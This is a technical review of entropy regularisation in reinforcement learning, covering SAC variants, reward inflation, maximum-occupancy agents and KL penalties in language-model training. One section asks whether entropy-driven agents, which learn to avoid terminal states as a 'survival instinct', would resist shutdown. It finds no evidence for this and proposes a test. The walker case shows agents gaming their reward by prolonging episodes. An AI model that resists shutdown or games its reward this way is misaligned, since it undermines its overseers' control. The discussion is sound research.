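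The experiments compared SAC with two modified versions. *SACLite* removes entropy from the critic's target but keeps it in the actor's update as an entropy cost. *SACZero* keeps the entropy reward but subtracts its moving average, so an average step earns no bonus. All other settings were the same, and each version ran with nine random seeds.

With τ fixed at 0.2, SAC rarely finished, and its estimate of the task's value kept rising during training. SACLite and SACZero both learned to reach the end. SACLite's actor objective still favoured varied actions, but its critic counted only the penalty for each step. A policy that balanced these two effects exactly would take about 20 steps on average, ignoring discounting, which is five times the shortest route but well within the limit.

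Automatic tuning of τ eventually brought SAC to a perfect success rate, but SAC needed more experience than the other two, and its value estimates rose far above the true return before falling back. It was slower because τ took time to fall below about 0.07, the point at which even a uniform policy's entropy bonus no longer offsets the penalty for a step. If the optimiser lowered ln τ by its full learning rate at every update, τ would take roughly 10,000 of the experiment's 45,000 updates to fall from 0.2 to 0.07.

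Starting with a lower τ would shorten the delay, but it would also reduce exploration when the agent has learned the least. The problem can also arise with a larger step penalty. With six action dimensions, a uniform policy would earn six times the entropy bonus it earns with one, enough to outweigh a step penalty of 0.30.

In the next experiment, reaching the right-hand node no longer ended the episode, so the agent could stay there without penalty and keep collecting entropy. All three versions learned to go to the node and remain there, as the explanation predicts, since every state now offered an entropy bonus. The entropy reward did not visibly improve exploration either.

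### The walker that did the splits

SimpleChain is designed to expose the problem, so Yu and colleagues also used two standard tasks in which a two-legged robot walks across randomly generated terrain. The robot earns a total reward of up to 300 for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls, which ends the episode. The harder task adds obstacles, pits and stairs. They trained each version of the algorithm for 5 million steps, with τ starting at 1 and tuned automatically.

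On the ordinary terrain, SAC learned more slowly than the other two and finished with a lower return. To find out why, the researchers examined one of its policies after 2 million steps. The robot was doing the splits on the ground without moving forward. It didn't fall in this position, so the episode continued until the 1,600-step limit.

The training record fits the explanation that entropy kept the robot doing the splits. Most episodes began to reach the time limit just after 1 million steps, when the entropy reward was still positive. Tuning τ had removed most of that reward by about 1.2 million steps, but the robot was still doing the splits at 2 million.

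Entropy was probably not the only reason for the splits, because the position also avoids the penalty of 100 for falling. SACLite and SACZero faced the same penalty but quickly abandoned this behaviour, which suggests that the entropy reward prolonged a poor solution that the task already encouraged. The account of the splits comes from inspecting a policy partway through training, so it doesn't show how many of the nine SAC runs went through the same stage.

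On the harder terrain, SACZero did worse than SACLite. Subtracting the average entropy reward removes the general incentive to prolong the episode, but the agent still gains reward in states where its entropy is above average and loses it in states where its entropy is below average. The entropy reward can therefore interfere with the task even when its average is zero.

### Results on other tasks

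Reward inflation predicts that SAC should have trouble mainly in tasks where the agent can end the episode. The results of Yu and colleagues' wider comparison, which also used nine seeds per setting, don't follow that pattern closely.

| Tasks | Can the agent end the episode? | SAC compared with SACLite |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, ordinary and hard terrain | Yes | Worse |
| Hopper, Ant and Walker2d | Yes | About the same |
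| HalfCheetah | No | About the same |
| Robot arm pushing a box, or picking it up | No | Much worse |
| Eight DeepMind Control tasks | No | Much worse on three, almost the same on five |
| Six navigation tasks with safety limits | No | Slower on four, and on the other two less successful and still over the limit |

Hopper, Ant and Walker2d are the most informative cases for reward inflation. Their episodes can end early, yet the three versions of the algorithm learned at nearly the same rate. A likely reason is that these episodes end early when the robot gets into a bad position, which also stops it from earning task reward, so an extra incentive to keep going supports the task. In SimpleChain, the task is to finish quickly, so the same incentive works against it.

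Delayed termination can't explain SAC's failures in tasks without an early ending, which the next section discusses. Because of these failures, a poor score for SAC in an episodic task doesn't by itself show that the agent was avoiding the end of the episode. The evidence from the walker is stronger because the researchers recorded episode lengths and observed the robot's behaviour.

Lowering the starting temperature τ from 1 to 0.1 helped SAC on the ordinary walker task and a lunar-landing task, but it hurt SACLite on the hard terrain and SACZero in a car-racing task, apparently because both needed more exploration at the start. A lower τ reduces the distortion from the entropy reward, but it also weakens the actor's incentive to try different actions. SACLite separates these two effects, and it did consistently well on these tasks with τ starting at 1.

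Yu and colleagues also checked whether removing the entropy reward would make the agent less robust, a comparison that Eysenbach and Levine's experiments had not included. They trained agents to cross an open area and then placed an L-shaped obstacle in the way. Over 500 test episodes, SAC averaged a return of 9.46 and SACLite 9.68. The best possible return without the obstacle was about 10.3. An agent can therefore cope with this kind of change without an entropy reward. The gap between the two is small and comes from a single task, so it doesn't show that SACLite is more robust.

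They recommended removing entropy from the critic, or making the entropy term average zero where a designer really needs it. They presented this as practical advice and did not claim that the entropy-regularised return was a mistaken objective.

### Later work and current practice

The strongest later support for removing entropy from the critic comes from Atari games, where the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions. In *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani (2025) asked why SAC performs poorly on these games. As in SACLite, they removed entropy from the critic, left it in the actor and continued to tune τ automatically. Across 20 games with five seeds each, this version performed much better than standard discrete SAC.

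Performance was measured on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, and the middle half of the results was averaged. The modified algorithm scored 0.92. DQN, which learns action values without a separate actor, scored 0.78, and PPO scored 0.68. The modification also improved performance on 20 more games from other consoles, which have many more possible actions.

When entropy was removed from the actor as well as the critic, discrete SAC's policy entropy fell sharply and it scored no better than random play. Discrete SAC therefore needed the actor's entropy term, even though it did not need the critic's.

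Asad and colleagues also found that SAC could do well with entropy in the critic if they chose a fixed τ separately for each game. The poor results came from combining the critic's entropy with tuning τ automatically. This is consistent with reward inflation, since a badly chosen τ makes the bonus too large, but the changing entropy reward might also have made values harder to learn. We can't tell from game scores alone which explanation is right, or whether the agents were prolonging their episodes.

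Their theoretical analysis allows the actor and the critic to use different entropy weights. When a problem is small enough to store a value for every action in every state, they prove that the policy comes close to the optimum of the entropy-regularised return, with an error that depends on the difference between the two weights. If the critic's weight is zero, the error is proportional to τ. This error measures distance from an optimum that includes the entropy bonus, so a designer who cares only about task reward needn't regard it as a loss.

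Recent descriptions of SAC still put entropy in the critic's target. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general text, derives the target from the soft Bellman equation and includes the marker for the end of an episode. It also says that SAC does not seek randomness for its own sake, because the value of a clearly better action can outweigh the entropy term. This is true of the actor's choice in a single state, but in SimpleChain the learned value already includes the entropy of later steps, so the action that looks clearly better is the one that avoids finishing.

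As an example of current settings, *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) uses SAC to train a simulated underwater robot to follow a pipeline, with a bonus for completing the route. Entropy remains in the critic's target. The algorithm tunes τ towards a target entropy of −1.8 but can't lower it below 0.018, so the entropy term never disappears.

This set-up uses a discount factor of 0.95 instead of the default 0.99, which the paper explains by reference to the completion bonus. The lower factor also limits how much entropy can accumulate. Late in training, at the target entropy and the lowest τ, the entropy term imposes a penalty of about 0.03 per step. The total discounted penalty for continuing forever would be about 0.65 with the lower factor and 3.2 with the default. The entropy term would therefore give the robot a slight reason to finish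 sooner, the opposite of its effect in SimpleChain.

### Agents with no task reward

In the experiments so far, entropy competed with a task. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, removed the task and made entropy the whole objective. They propose this *maximum occupancy principle* as a theory of animal behaviour, in which food and safety matter because they let the animal keep moving in varied ways. *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* describes the principle as reversing the usual account, in which curiosity exists to serve reward.

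The return in this theory is a discounted sum of the policy entropy and the entropy of the next state given the action, which has its own weight. When that weight is zero, the agent maximises the entropy-regularised return of a task whose rewards are all zero. The temperature then does not affect behaviour, because it multiplies the value of every policy equally.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues derive the use of entropy from a few conditions. A less probable path should add more "occupancy", the amount added should vary smoothly with the path's probability, and the occupancy of two steps should be the sum of the occupancies of each. Since the probability of a two-step path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, the formula for occupancy has to turn products into sums. Only a negative logarithm of the probability satisfies all the conditions, and its average is the entropy.

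The first test used a grid of four rooms with food in one corner of each. The agent could choose from up to nine movements and used one unit of energy per step. If its energy ran out, it entered an *absorbing state*, which it could never leave. A second agent, used for comparison, earned a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive, plus a tiny reward for reaching food.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made the second agent act at random 45% of the time, the highest rate at which it still survived as long as the entropy agent. It still spent most of its time near one food source. The entropy agent stored up energy and visited all four rooms. When its energy was low, it went to the food with almost no variation in its movements. A third agent that moved purely at random died before it had explored much of the grid.

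In another grid, a simulated mouse had to reach food guarded by a cat. The entropy-driven mouse learned to lure the cat around an obstacle and then run to the food, going clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. A mouse rewarded for staying alive used the same strategy but went clockwise about 90% of the time. In a third task, the agent controlled a cart with a pole hinged on top, and the episode ended if the pole tilted by more than 36 degrees. The survival-rewarded agent held the pole nearly upright, while the entropy agent swung it from side to side within the 36-degree limit.

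These small tasks were solved by calculation, so errors in a neural network can't account for the behaviour. Another experiment used SAC to train a simulated four-legged robot with every task reward set to zero. An episode ended if the robot's body touched the ground or rose too high. The robot learned to stay up, walk, jump and spin. When an energy supply and a source of food were added, it went straight to the food and then wandered freely.

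In one task, an agent could use a lever to open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet, and its behaviour depended on the weight given to next-state entropy. With no weight on next-state entropy, the agent left the fence open about half the time, because operating the lever was just another way to vary its actions. When both entropies had equal weight, it left the fence open almost all the time, because a free pet made the next state less predictable. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe this as a basic form of altruism, although the agent's objective rewards unpredictability from any source equally.

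Agents with a high weight on next-state entropy were drawn to a room full of random movement, even though their actions had no reliable effect there. Agents with a longer planning horizon spent less time in the room because they couldn't count on reaching food.

### Why these agents avoid absorbing states

An absorbing state in these tasks allows only one action, staying there. The agent's action entropy is therefore zero at every future step, and the state's value is zero. No state has a lower value, because entropy is never negative when actions are discrete. A state where the agent could choose evenly among nine actions forever would be worth about 220 at γ = 0.99 and τ = 1. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues therefore say that the framework "implicitly incorporates a survival instinct".

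This result depends on how the researchers count actions after death. If a dead agent could still choose among nine actions that did nothing, its policy entropy could be as high as that of a living agent in the open, and the entropy objective would give agents no reason to stay alive. In SAC, the end-of-episode marker has the same effect as removing the actions, because it sets all later entropy to zero.

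A KL penalty with a uniform reference also removes the effect, because it gives no bonus for having more actions. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues confirm that the best policy is then a random walk that ignores absorbing states. Avoiding death therefore results from using absolute entropy with a positive value for continuing, not from regularisation in general.

Agents can also learn to avoid death without an entropy objective. The comparison agents did so because they earned a reward of 1 for each step alive. Entropy adds a preference for particular ways of living, which can conflict with survival. When the entropy agent controlling the cart gave weight to next-state entropy, it spent more time in a noisy half of the track, which could shorten its life considerably.

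### Episode endings and shutdown

The results of Yu and colleagues and of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues concern terminal states that are part of the task. Where the agents learned from experience, they reached these states during training, the critic learned that nothing of value followed, and the agents' own actions affected whether they got there. Neither group tested an instruction to shut down, and neither claims that the "survival instinct" is evidence that an agent trained with entropy would resist being switched off.

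Even in training, not every interruption has this effect. Yu and colleagues stopped episodes at a time limit so that agents would not get stuck, but they set the critic to estimate values as if the task continued. The walker's value estimates therefore lost no entropy reward when it reached step 1,600. The simulation stopped in both cases, but the effect on learning differed because the program recorded the stop differently.

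Shutting down a policy in use is different because learning has finished, so no update reflects what the agent lost. The policy responds only to its observations. If nothing in training connected an observation with being switched off, these experiments give no particular reason to expect the policy to act differently when an operator is about to stop it.

An experiment on shutdown would need to train agents in a setting where an operator sometimes tells them to stop and they can comply or continue. It would need to compare an entropy reward with an entropy penalty at the same task reward, and record how often each agent complied. The present results don't support a single prediction for all agents trained with entropy, because an agent with positive entropy gains reward from each extra step, while a SAC agent at its usual negative entropy target loses reward.

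## Experiments on tasks that need precise actions

SAC's failures on tasks with no early ending, such as pushing a box with a robot arm, need another explanation, which Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) offer in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*. In some states only a narrow range of actions works, so a good policy has low entropy there. If a worse state lets the agent act freely, an entropy reward can make that state look more valuable.

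### A task with a narrow target

The simplest example has two decisions, and each action is a number between −1 and 1. At the start, a negative number leads to a good state and any other number leads to a bad one. In the good state, an action within 0.1 of zero gives a reward of 1 and every other action gives −20. In the bad state, every action gives −1. An agent that maximises reward goes to the good state and then picks a number near zero.

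With τ = 1, the soft values of the two states are

$$V_{\text{good}} = \ln\big(0.2\,e^{1} + 1.8\,e^{-20}\big) \approx -0.61$$

$$V_{\text{bad}} = \ln\big(2\,e^{-1}\big) \approx -0.31$$

After one step of discounting at γ = 0.99, these become −0.60 and −0.30, which match the paper's own calculation. The good state earns 2 more in reward. But a uniform choice over its useful range, which is 0.2 wide, has an entropy of −1.61, whereas a uniform choice in the bad state has an entropy of 0.69. That difference of 2.30 outweighs the reward, and the Boltzmann policy goes to the bad state 57% of the time. The preference reverses once τ falls below 2/ln 10, or about 0.87. (The paper counts the final reward in full. Discounting it by one more step gives 58% and 0.86.)

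An entropy cost at the same temperature would send the agent to the good state 88% of the time, because the critic would compare rewards of 1 and −1. A KL penalty with a uniform reference wouldn't help here, although it did in the room with four actions. Both states have the same range of actions, so the penalty lowers both soft values by the same amount. The problem arises because only a tenth of that range is useful in the good state.

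At τ = 0.2, the agent would prefer the bad state only if that state's reward were within 0.46 of the good state's. This seemingly mild distortion grows with the number of action dimensions and the number of steps. Suppose a robot has to keep each of four actions within a tenth of its range at every step. Compared with acting freely, it gives up 1.84 per step in entropy bonus at τ = 0.2, or 184 in total at γ = 0.99.

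### What SAC and PPO learned

When Zhang and colleagues trained both algorithms on this task, PPO learned to go to the good state, but the mean of SAC's policy settled in the middle of the wrong half. They also trained a second critic on SAC's experience, without entropy, and this critic gave the correct half the higher value. SAC's data therefore contained enough information to choose correctly.

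SAC draws its actions from a bell curve and squeezes them into the permitted range. In the good state, this shape forces the agent to give up more entropy to be precise. Each miss carries a penalty of 20, so the curve has to be much narrower than the target to keep its tails from missing too often. SAC's curve had a standard deviation of 0.027, which gives an entropy of about −2.2 instead of −1.61. Zhang and colleagues report values of −1.70 for the good side and −0.49 for the bad side. Recalculating from the means and spreads in the paper gives about −1.19 and −0.31, so the bad side has the higher value either way. Even with the best possible bell curve in the good state, τ would have to fall to about 0.73 before the agent preferred the good side.

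A bell curve also has a single peak, so at the start its mean must lie on one side or the other. If the agent modestly prefers the wrong side, using the mean action, as is common when evaluating SAC, makes it choose that side every time. When the agent samples its actions instead, the entropy term favours a wide curve, and the best curve for the reported values puts only about 70% of its probability on the wrong side. Zhang and colleagues write that almost all episodes end in the bad state, which is more consistent with using the mean action than with sampling.

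### Adding a trap to any task

The toy task generalises to a recipe for altering any task with continuous actions, which Zhang and colleagues call an *entropic bifurcation extension*. Pick a state s, and insert a new state in front of each state that can follow it. Each inserted state has two ranges of actions. Actions in the range A₁ lead on to the original next state, and actions in A₂ end the task. The soft value of the inserted state is

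$$V = \tau \ln\big(|A_1|\,e^{Q_1/\tau} + |A_2|\,e^{Q_2/\tau}\big)$$

where |A₁| and |A₂| are the widths of the ranges, Q₁ is the value of continuing and Q₂ is the value of ending. By adjusting the widths and the reward for ending, one can make V any number.

To make the regularised optimum at s match a chosen policy π, the recipe works backwards from the values that would produce it:

$$Q(s,a) = v + \tau \ln \pi(a|s)$$

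With these values, the Boltzmann policy is π and the soft value of s is v. Setting v to the original soft value of s leaves the policy in all earlier states unchanged. The inserted states then need soft values that produce the required Q.

The inserted state doesn't change the behaviour of an agent that maximises only reward. A small reward for continuing compensates for the discount on the extra step, so the agent passes through the state as long as ending the task is worse than continuing. But the inserted state can have a high soft value if the range of actions that end the task is wide enough. Zhang and colleagues conclude that applying the recipe to every state can reduce the return of the regularised optimum to that of the worst policy in the original task, without reducing the best policy's return.

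The theorem as stated is a little too broad. The recipe attaches values to next states, so two actions with the same reward and the same next state always get the same probability density. In the toy task, for example, no inserted state could make the agent prefer −0.9 to −0.1 at the start. The Boltzmann policy can also come very close to a deterministic policy but never match it. Within those limits, the argument works for tasks in which each action leads to its own next state.

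The earlier bound of τ ln|A|/(1 − γ) applies only to discrete actions, so the unlimited loss doesn't contradict it. With continuous actions, one range can be any number of times wider than another, so the difference in their entropy has no limit.

This existence proof shows that entropy regularisation can be unsafe in some continuous tasks, but it doesn't show that ordinary tasks contain such traps. Whoever builds the extension chooses its widths and rewards to suit a particular temperature τ, and lowering τ afterwards can undo the effect.

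### Driving, flying and walking

To look for the effect in more realistic settings, Zhang and colleagues compared SAC and PPO on three simulated control tasks, with five random seeds each. In Vehicle, a car follows a curved track at high speed, and its tyres can slip. In Quadrotor, a drone follows a straight path, and the agent sets the speed of each rotor. Opencat is a four-legged robot with eight joints. SAC did worse than PPO on all three tasks.

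SAC quickly learned to control a simplified drone, where the agent set only thrust and pitch, but it always failed on the realistic drone, where PPO succeeded. The simplified drone needs less precise control, but it also has fewer actions to learn and is easier to keep stable, so the comparison doesn't isolate the role of precision.

They again trained a critic without entropy alongside SAC's own and plotted both critics' values at critical moments. In one Vehicle state, where the car was about to leave the track, the critic without entropy gave high values to a small region of actions that braked and steered back, and PPO's action was in that region. SAC's critic gave high values to a broad region, and the SAC policy steered further away. In Quadrotor, the critic without entropy gave higher values to actions with more thrust from the rear rotor, which PPO applied, while SAC's policy didn't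 push upwards hard enough to stay on the path.

These plots show that entropy changed the ranking of actions in the states examined. However, a disagreement between the two critics doesn't by itself prove that SAC's choice was wrong in the long run. The plain critic estimates the reward SAC's current policy would go on to earn, including the effect of any later mistakes caused by its random actions, rather than the reward the best policy would earn.

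### Removing the entropy reward where it distorts values

A better test changes only the use of entropy, as Zhang and colleagues did with SAC-AdaEnt, which trains both critics throughout. In each state, it samples several actions and compares their values under the two critics. If the values are similar, the actor uses the soft ones; otherwise, it uses the plain ones. The actor's own entropy term stays in place either way, so the algorithm in effect switches between an entropy reward and an entropy cost from state to state.

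The table gives mean returns, where higher is better, and standard deviations. Hopper is the one-legged robot from earlier experiments, and SAC normally does well on it.

| Algorithm | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, τ fixed at 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| SAC, τ tuned automatically | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |

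On Quadrotor, SAC-AdaEnt roughly halved the loss and gave much more consistent results. The improvement on Vehicle is less certain. If these figures also come from five runs, the difference from ordinary SAC is only about one and a half times its standard error. Zhang and colleagues made the same change to soft Q-learning, which improved from −2,715 to −2,078 on Vehicle and from −6,083 to −4,499 on Quadrotor. The modified soft Q-learning still did far worse than SAC on Quadrotor, so something else must have caused most of its poor performance there.

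This is the paper's strongest evidence that the entropy reward itself does harm, because the rest of the algorithm stays almost the same. The comparison didn't include SACLite, which uses the plain critic everywhere, so it doesn't show that switching between critics is better than doing that.

The similarity measure can also miss differences in how the critics rank actions. It is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of values, which is close to 1 whenever all the values are large and have the same sign. If one critic gives two actions −100 and −101 and the other gives −101 and −100, the cosine is above 0.9999, even though the critics rank the actions in opposite orders. Zhang and colleagues don't propose SAC-AdaEnt as a practical algorithm, because comparing values across the whole range of actions is unrealistic in many dimensions.

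### Tasks where the distortion helped

SAC outperformed PPO on the other three tasks, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the same distortion of values.

In Obstacle2D, an agent has to reach a goal behind a wall. It earns reward for getting closer, gains 500 at the goal and loses 200 if it hits the wall. One large step can take it past either end of the wall, but moving straight ahead brings an immediate reward. PPO moved to the space in front of the wall and stayed there. Its actions became less varied during training, making it even less likely to try a step around the end. The soft values drew SAC's policy towards the ends of the wall, and it reached the goal with an average return of 502.

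Acrobot is a two-link arm that hangs from a fixed shoulder and has a motor only at the elbow. The agent has to swing the arm upright and balance it. PPO and SAC both learned the swing, but PPO's policy lost its variety too early and the arm kept falling. SAC learned to apply a torque near the top that cancelled the arm's momentum. Balancing the arm also requires precise control, so the need for precision doesn't by itself predict that SAC will fail.

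In one state partway through training on Hopper, the plain critic gave higher values to stable poses, while SAC's policy leaned the robot forward, which was riskier and had a lower value at that point. Leaning forward later led to faster hopping and higher reward. The plain critic and SAC's critic had also differed in Vehicle, and only the final results showed that the difference helped in Hopper and hurt in Vehicle.

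SAC-AdaEnt kept most of these advantages. Its average return was 501.5 on Obstacle2D and −36 on Acrobot, where SAC scored −45. On Hopper, its average return was slightly lower than SAC's, and its returns varied three times as much between runs.

PPO had no entropy term in these experiments, so SAC's success shows that PPO needed more exploration, but not that the exploration had to come from an entropy reward. On Hopper, SACLite learned about as fast as SAC, and Ahmed and colleagues obtained large gains just by making the actions more random during training. An entropy term may not be necessary. When Asad and colleagues switched off entropy in both the actor and the critic on Atari games, several of their algorithms still performed well if the actor took ten optimisation steps per update instead of one. The extra steps also kept the policy's entropy higher.

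### Other differences between SAC and PPO

SAC and PPO differ in much more than entropy. SAC reuses old experience, takes the lower of two value estimates and updates its networks after every step, while PPO uses clipping. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, SAC's actor also had a learning rate about three times PPO's on Vehicle and ten times PPO's on Opencat. Any of these differences could affect which algorithm does better on a difficult task.

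The results also depend on the temperature τ, which was fixed at 0.2 for every task in the main comparison, although the rewards had very different scales. Tuning τ automatically helped on some of the tasks where SAC had failed but not on others, and SAC still didn't overtake PPO. Tuning sets a single temperature for all states, so it can't make entropy low at a critical moment and high elsewhere, except through differences in the learned values.

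Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Entropy*, also point out that tuning τ changes the critic's targets, so the critic has to keep relearning values even if the task and the policy stay the same. They trained separate critics for reward and entropy, neither of which depends on τ, and combined them only when updating the actor, so the agent still had an entropy reward. They also tuned τ to control the total entropy of an episode instead of the entropy at each step.

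On Ant, a four-legged robot, this method scored an average of 8,640, compared with 7,086 for the algorithm it was built on. Some of SAC's failures may therefore come from unstable value estimates rather than a preference for freedom of action. These could include its failures on robot-arm tasks, where nobody has tested either explanation directly. Zhan and colleagues also lowered the entropy budget for Humanoid and Walker2d, because overly random actions make those robots fall, so the results on these two tasks combine the effects of separate critics and less entropy.

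### Later comparisons

No independent group appears to have repeated the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, but other researchers have examined why SAC performs worse than PPO on robots. In *Getting SAC to Work on a Massive Parallel Simulator* (2025), Antonin Raffin traced much of the problem to task design. Simulators often allow a range of actions far wider than the robot needs. PPO starts with small actions near the middle of the range, but SAC spreads its actions across the whole range and moves the robot erratically. Raffin reports in the second part of the post that SAC worked as well as PPO with better action limits and further tuning.

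Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, tested similar changes on five four-legged robots and two humanoids walking over rough ground. They set the action limits from the robots' joints, began training with small random movements, corrected the treatment of time limits and let the critic learn from five steps of reward. With entropy still in the critic's target and τ tuned automatically, SAC matched PPO on the four-legged robots and beat it on the humanoids, using rewards originally designed for PPO. SAC took longer to train and varied more between runs.

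This shows that SAC can lag behind PPO for reasons that have little to do with the entropy reward, but it doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues. Tighter action limits also reduce the entropy an agent gives up by being precise. If the toy task allowed only actions between −0.2 and 0.2 after the first decision, half the range would be useful in the good state. The entropy difference would fall from 2.30 to 0.69, and the agent would prefer the correct side at τ = 1. Sabatini and colleagues also started τ at 0.001, 1/200 of the fixed value in the earlier experiments, and lowered the discount factor to 0.97, which limits how much entropy can accumulate. They say it is still unclear when entropy-driven exploration helps and when it hurts.

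Other teams have also kept the entropy term and trained humanoids successfully. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) stabilised a fast version of SAC that had been unreliable on these robots, and used it to control all of a humanoid's joints. *FastDSAC* (2026) describes a related algorithm whose policies ran on a real Unitree G1 robot without further training, though it credits part of that success to an established method for transferring policies from simulation.

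*PPO vs. SAC* (Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu, 2026), a recent comparison, reverses the ranking on a task that demands precision. A simulated spacecraft with two robot arms had to learn to bring both grippers to set positions and angles without a collision. Across five seeds, SAC succeeded in 78.6% of attempts and PPO in 7.4%. PPO tended to stay where it could keep collecting the rewards meant to guide it towards the target, instead of finishing the task. SAC could also learn repeatedly from its rare early successes.

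The arms need a precise final pose, but each joint moves by at most 0.05 radians per step, so the agent can usually correct a poor action with the next one. In the toy task, a single miss ends the episode with a large penalty. Zhang and colleagues' argument depends on this difference, because random actions do the most damage when the agent can't recover from a mistake.

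## Language models and the penalty for leaving the reference model

A language model writes a response one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its vocabulary can hold 100,000 tokens, but at most points only a few of them continue the text sensibly. Choosing uniformly among all 100,000 has an entropy of 11.5 per token, or about 2,300 over a 200-token response. Even at τ = 0.001, the entropy reward for this gibberish would be 2.3, more than twice the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer.

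Language-model training therefore usually replaces the plain entropy term with a KL penalty, weighted by β, for diverging from the model as it was before reinforcement learning, though several recent methods use no penalty. The penalty is zero if the model is unchanged. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) write in *A Comedy of Estimators* that designers hope the penalty will prevent drifting language, exploitation of flaws in the reward, and loss of earlier skills.

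The penalty still contains an entropy term, as an identity in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) makes clear:

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y)\ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

The second term is a bonus for responses to which the reference model gives high probability.

### The penalised optimum

Treat the whole response y as one choice with reward R(y). The policy should maximise the expected reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference. Define

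$$G(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp(R(y)/\beta)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\,\exp(R(y')/\beta)$$

Taking logarithms gives R(y) = β ln G(y) − β ln π_ref(y) + β ln Z. If one substitutes this for the reward, the reference terms cancel and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,G)$$

Since a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, G is the unique optimum. With a uniform reference it is the Boltzmann policy. In general, the ratio between two responses is

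$$\frac{G(y_1)}{G(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose a question has two correct answers, with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.0002 under the reference model. The reward is 1 for either correct answer and 0 for anything else the model writes.

| β | Common correct answer | Rare correct answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
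| Reference model | 2% | 0.02% | 98% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 0.05% | 94.7% |
| 0.2 | 74.6% | 0.75% | 24.6% |
| 0.1 | 98.8% | 0.99% | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 0.99% | 0% |

Lowering β removes the wrong answers, but the two correct ones stay at 100 to 1 throughout.

At β = 0.01, even a small reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by exp(10), or about 22,000. The rare answer becomes 220 times as likely as the common one if it has the higher reward, while the common answer becomes 2.2 million times as likely as the rare one if the gap is in its favour. The rare answer's higher reward outweighs its 100-fold lower reference probability only if β is below 0.1/ln 100, or about 0.022.

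### Habits of the reference model

By the identity above, the penalised objective is the same as rewarding each response with R(y) + β ln π_ref(y) and adding an entropy term with temperature β. In the example at β = 0.01, the common answer's effective reward is 0.046 higher than the rare one's. The designer never stated this preference, so it is an implicit objective in the sense used earlier. It applies to whatever the reward doesn't measure, such as phrasing, format or the choice between two valid proofs, and to any bias the reward doesn't penalise.

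A smaller β doesn't weaken this preference among equally good answers, because it shrinks the term that creates the preference and the entropy term by the same factor. When β is exactly 0, the objective no longer distinguishes these answers, so the update rule determines how likely each one becomes, as in the earlier examples with tied actions.

Unlike a plain entropy term, a KL penalty towards a language model doesn't favour an answer for having many paraphrases. If the reference model splits 2% probability among ten wordings of one answer, the ten together end up with the same probability as a single response that had the whole 2%.

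Some designers use both terms. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive the optimum when an entropy term of weight τ accompanies the KL penalty:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\beta+\tau)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta+\tau}\right)$$

When the entropy bonus and the penalty for leaving the reference model both have a weight of 0.01, the odds between the two correct answers end at 10 to 1, compared with 100 to 1 without the bonus. A reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 148 instead of 22,000. But the bonus flattens the reference model's distribution everywhere, including where that distribution keeps the text coherent.

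### Does the objective ask for narrow output?

Language models can lose variety after reinforcement learning. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the optimum is often narrow, so better training would only bring a model closer to it, whereas researchers often treat the loss as a failure of optimisation. They call a distribution *multimodal* if every high-reward response has a high probability, and identify two common conditions under which the optimum is not multimodal.

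The first condition is a weak penalty with rewards that vary. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 between two responses that are equally likely under the reference model makes the higher-reward response about 10^43 times as likely as the other. A plain entropy term of the same weight has the same effect. The second condition is equal rewards with very unequal probabilities under the reference model, as in the example with two correct answers.

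*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, saying that the penalty "prevents mode collapse" because every response keeps a positive probability. Every response does keep a positive probability, but a probability of 10^−43 is too small for the response ever to appear in practice.

With a weak penalty and varied rewards, the objective concentrates probability, as the title of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper suggests. Equal rewards give the title less support, because the objective then only preserves an imbalance that the reference model already had. If the reference divides its probability evenly among the correct answers, so does the optimum. Sinha and colleagues describe the penalty as opposing a collapse that comes from maximising expected return, which is a fair description for tied answers.

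The simplest language experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues shows why the distinction matters. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several values of β and several seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the two numbers. In most of them that number was 1, which the original model already produced more often.

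The penalised optimum would have kept the original model's odds of choosing 1 over 2. A run that settled on 2 therefore moved away from the optimum, and one that settled on 1 went further than the objective required, unless the original model hardly ever chose 2. The objective explains why training didn't make the two numbers equally likely, but the rest of the collapse must have come from the learning process.

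### Penalties in the other direction

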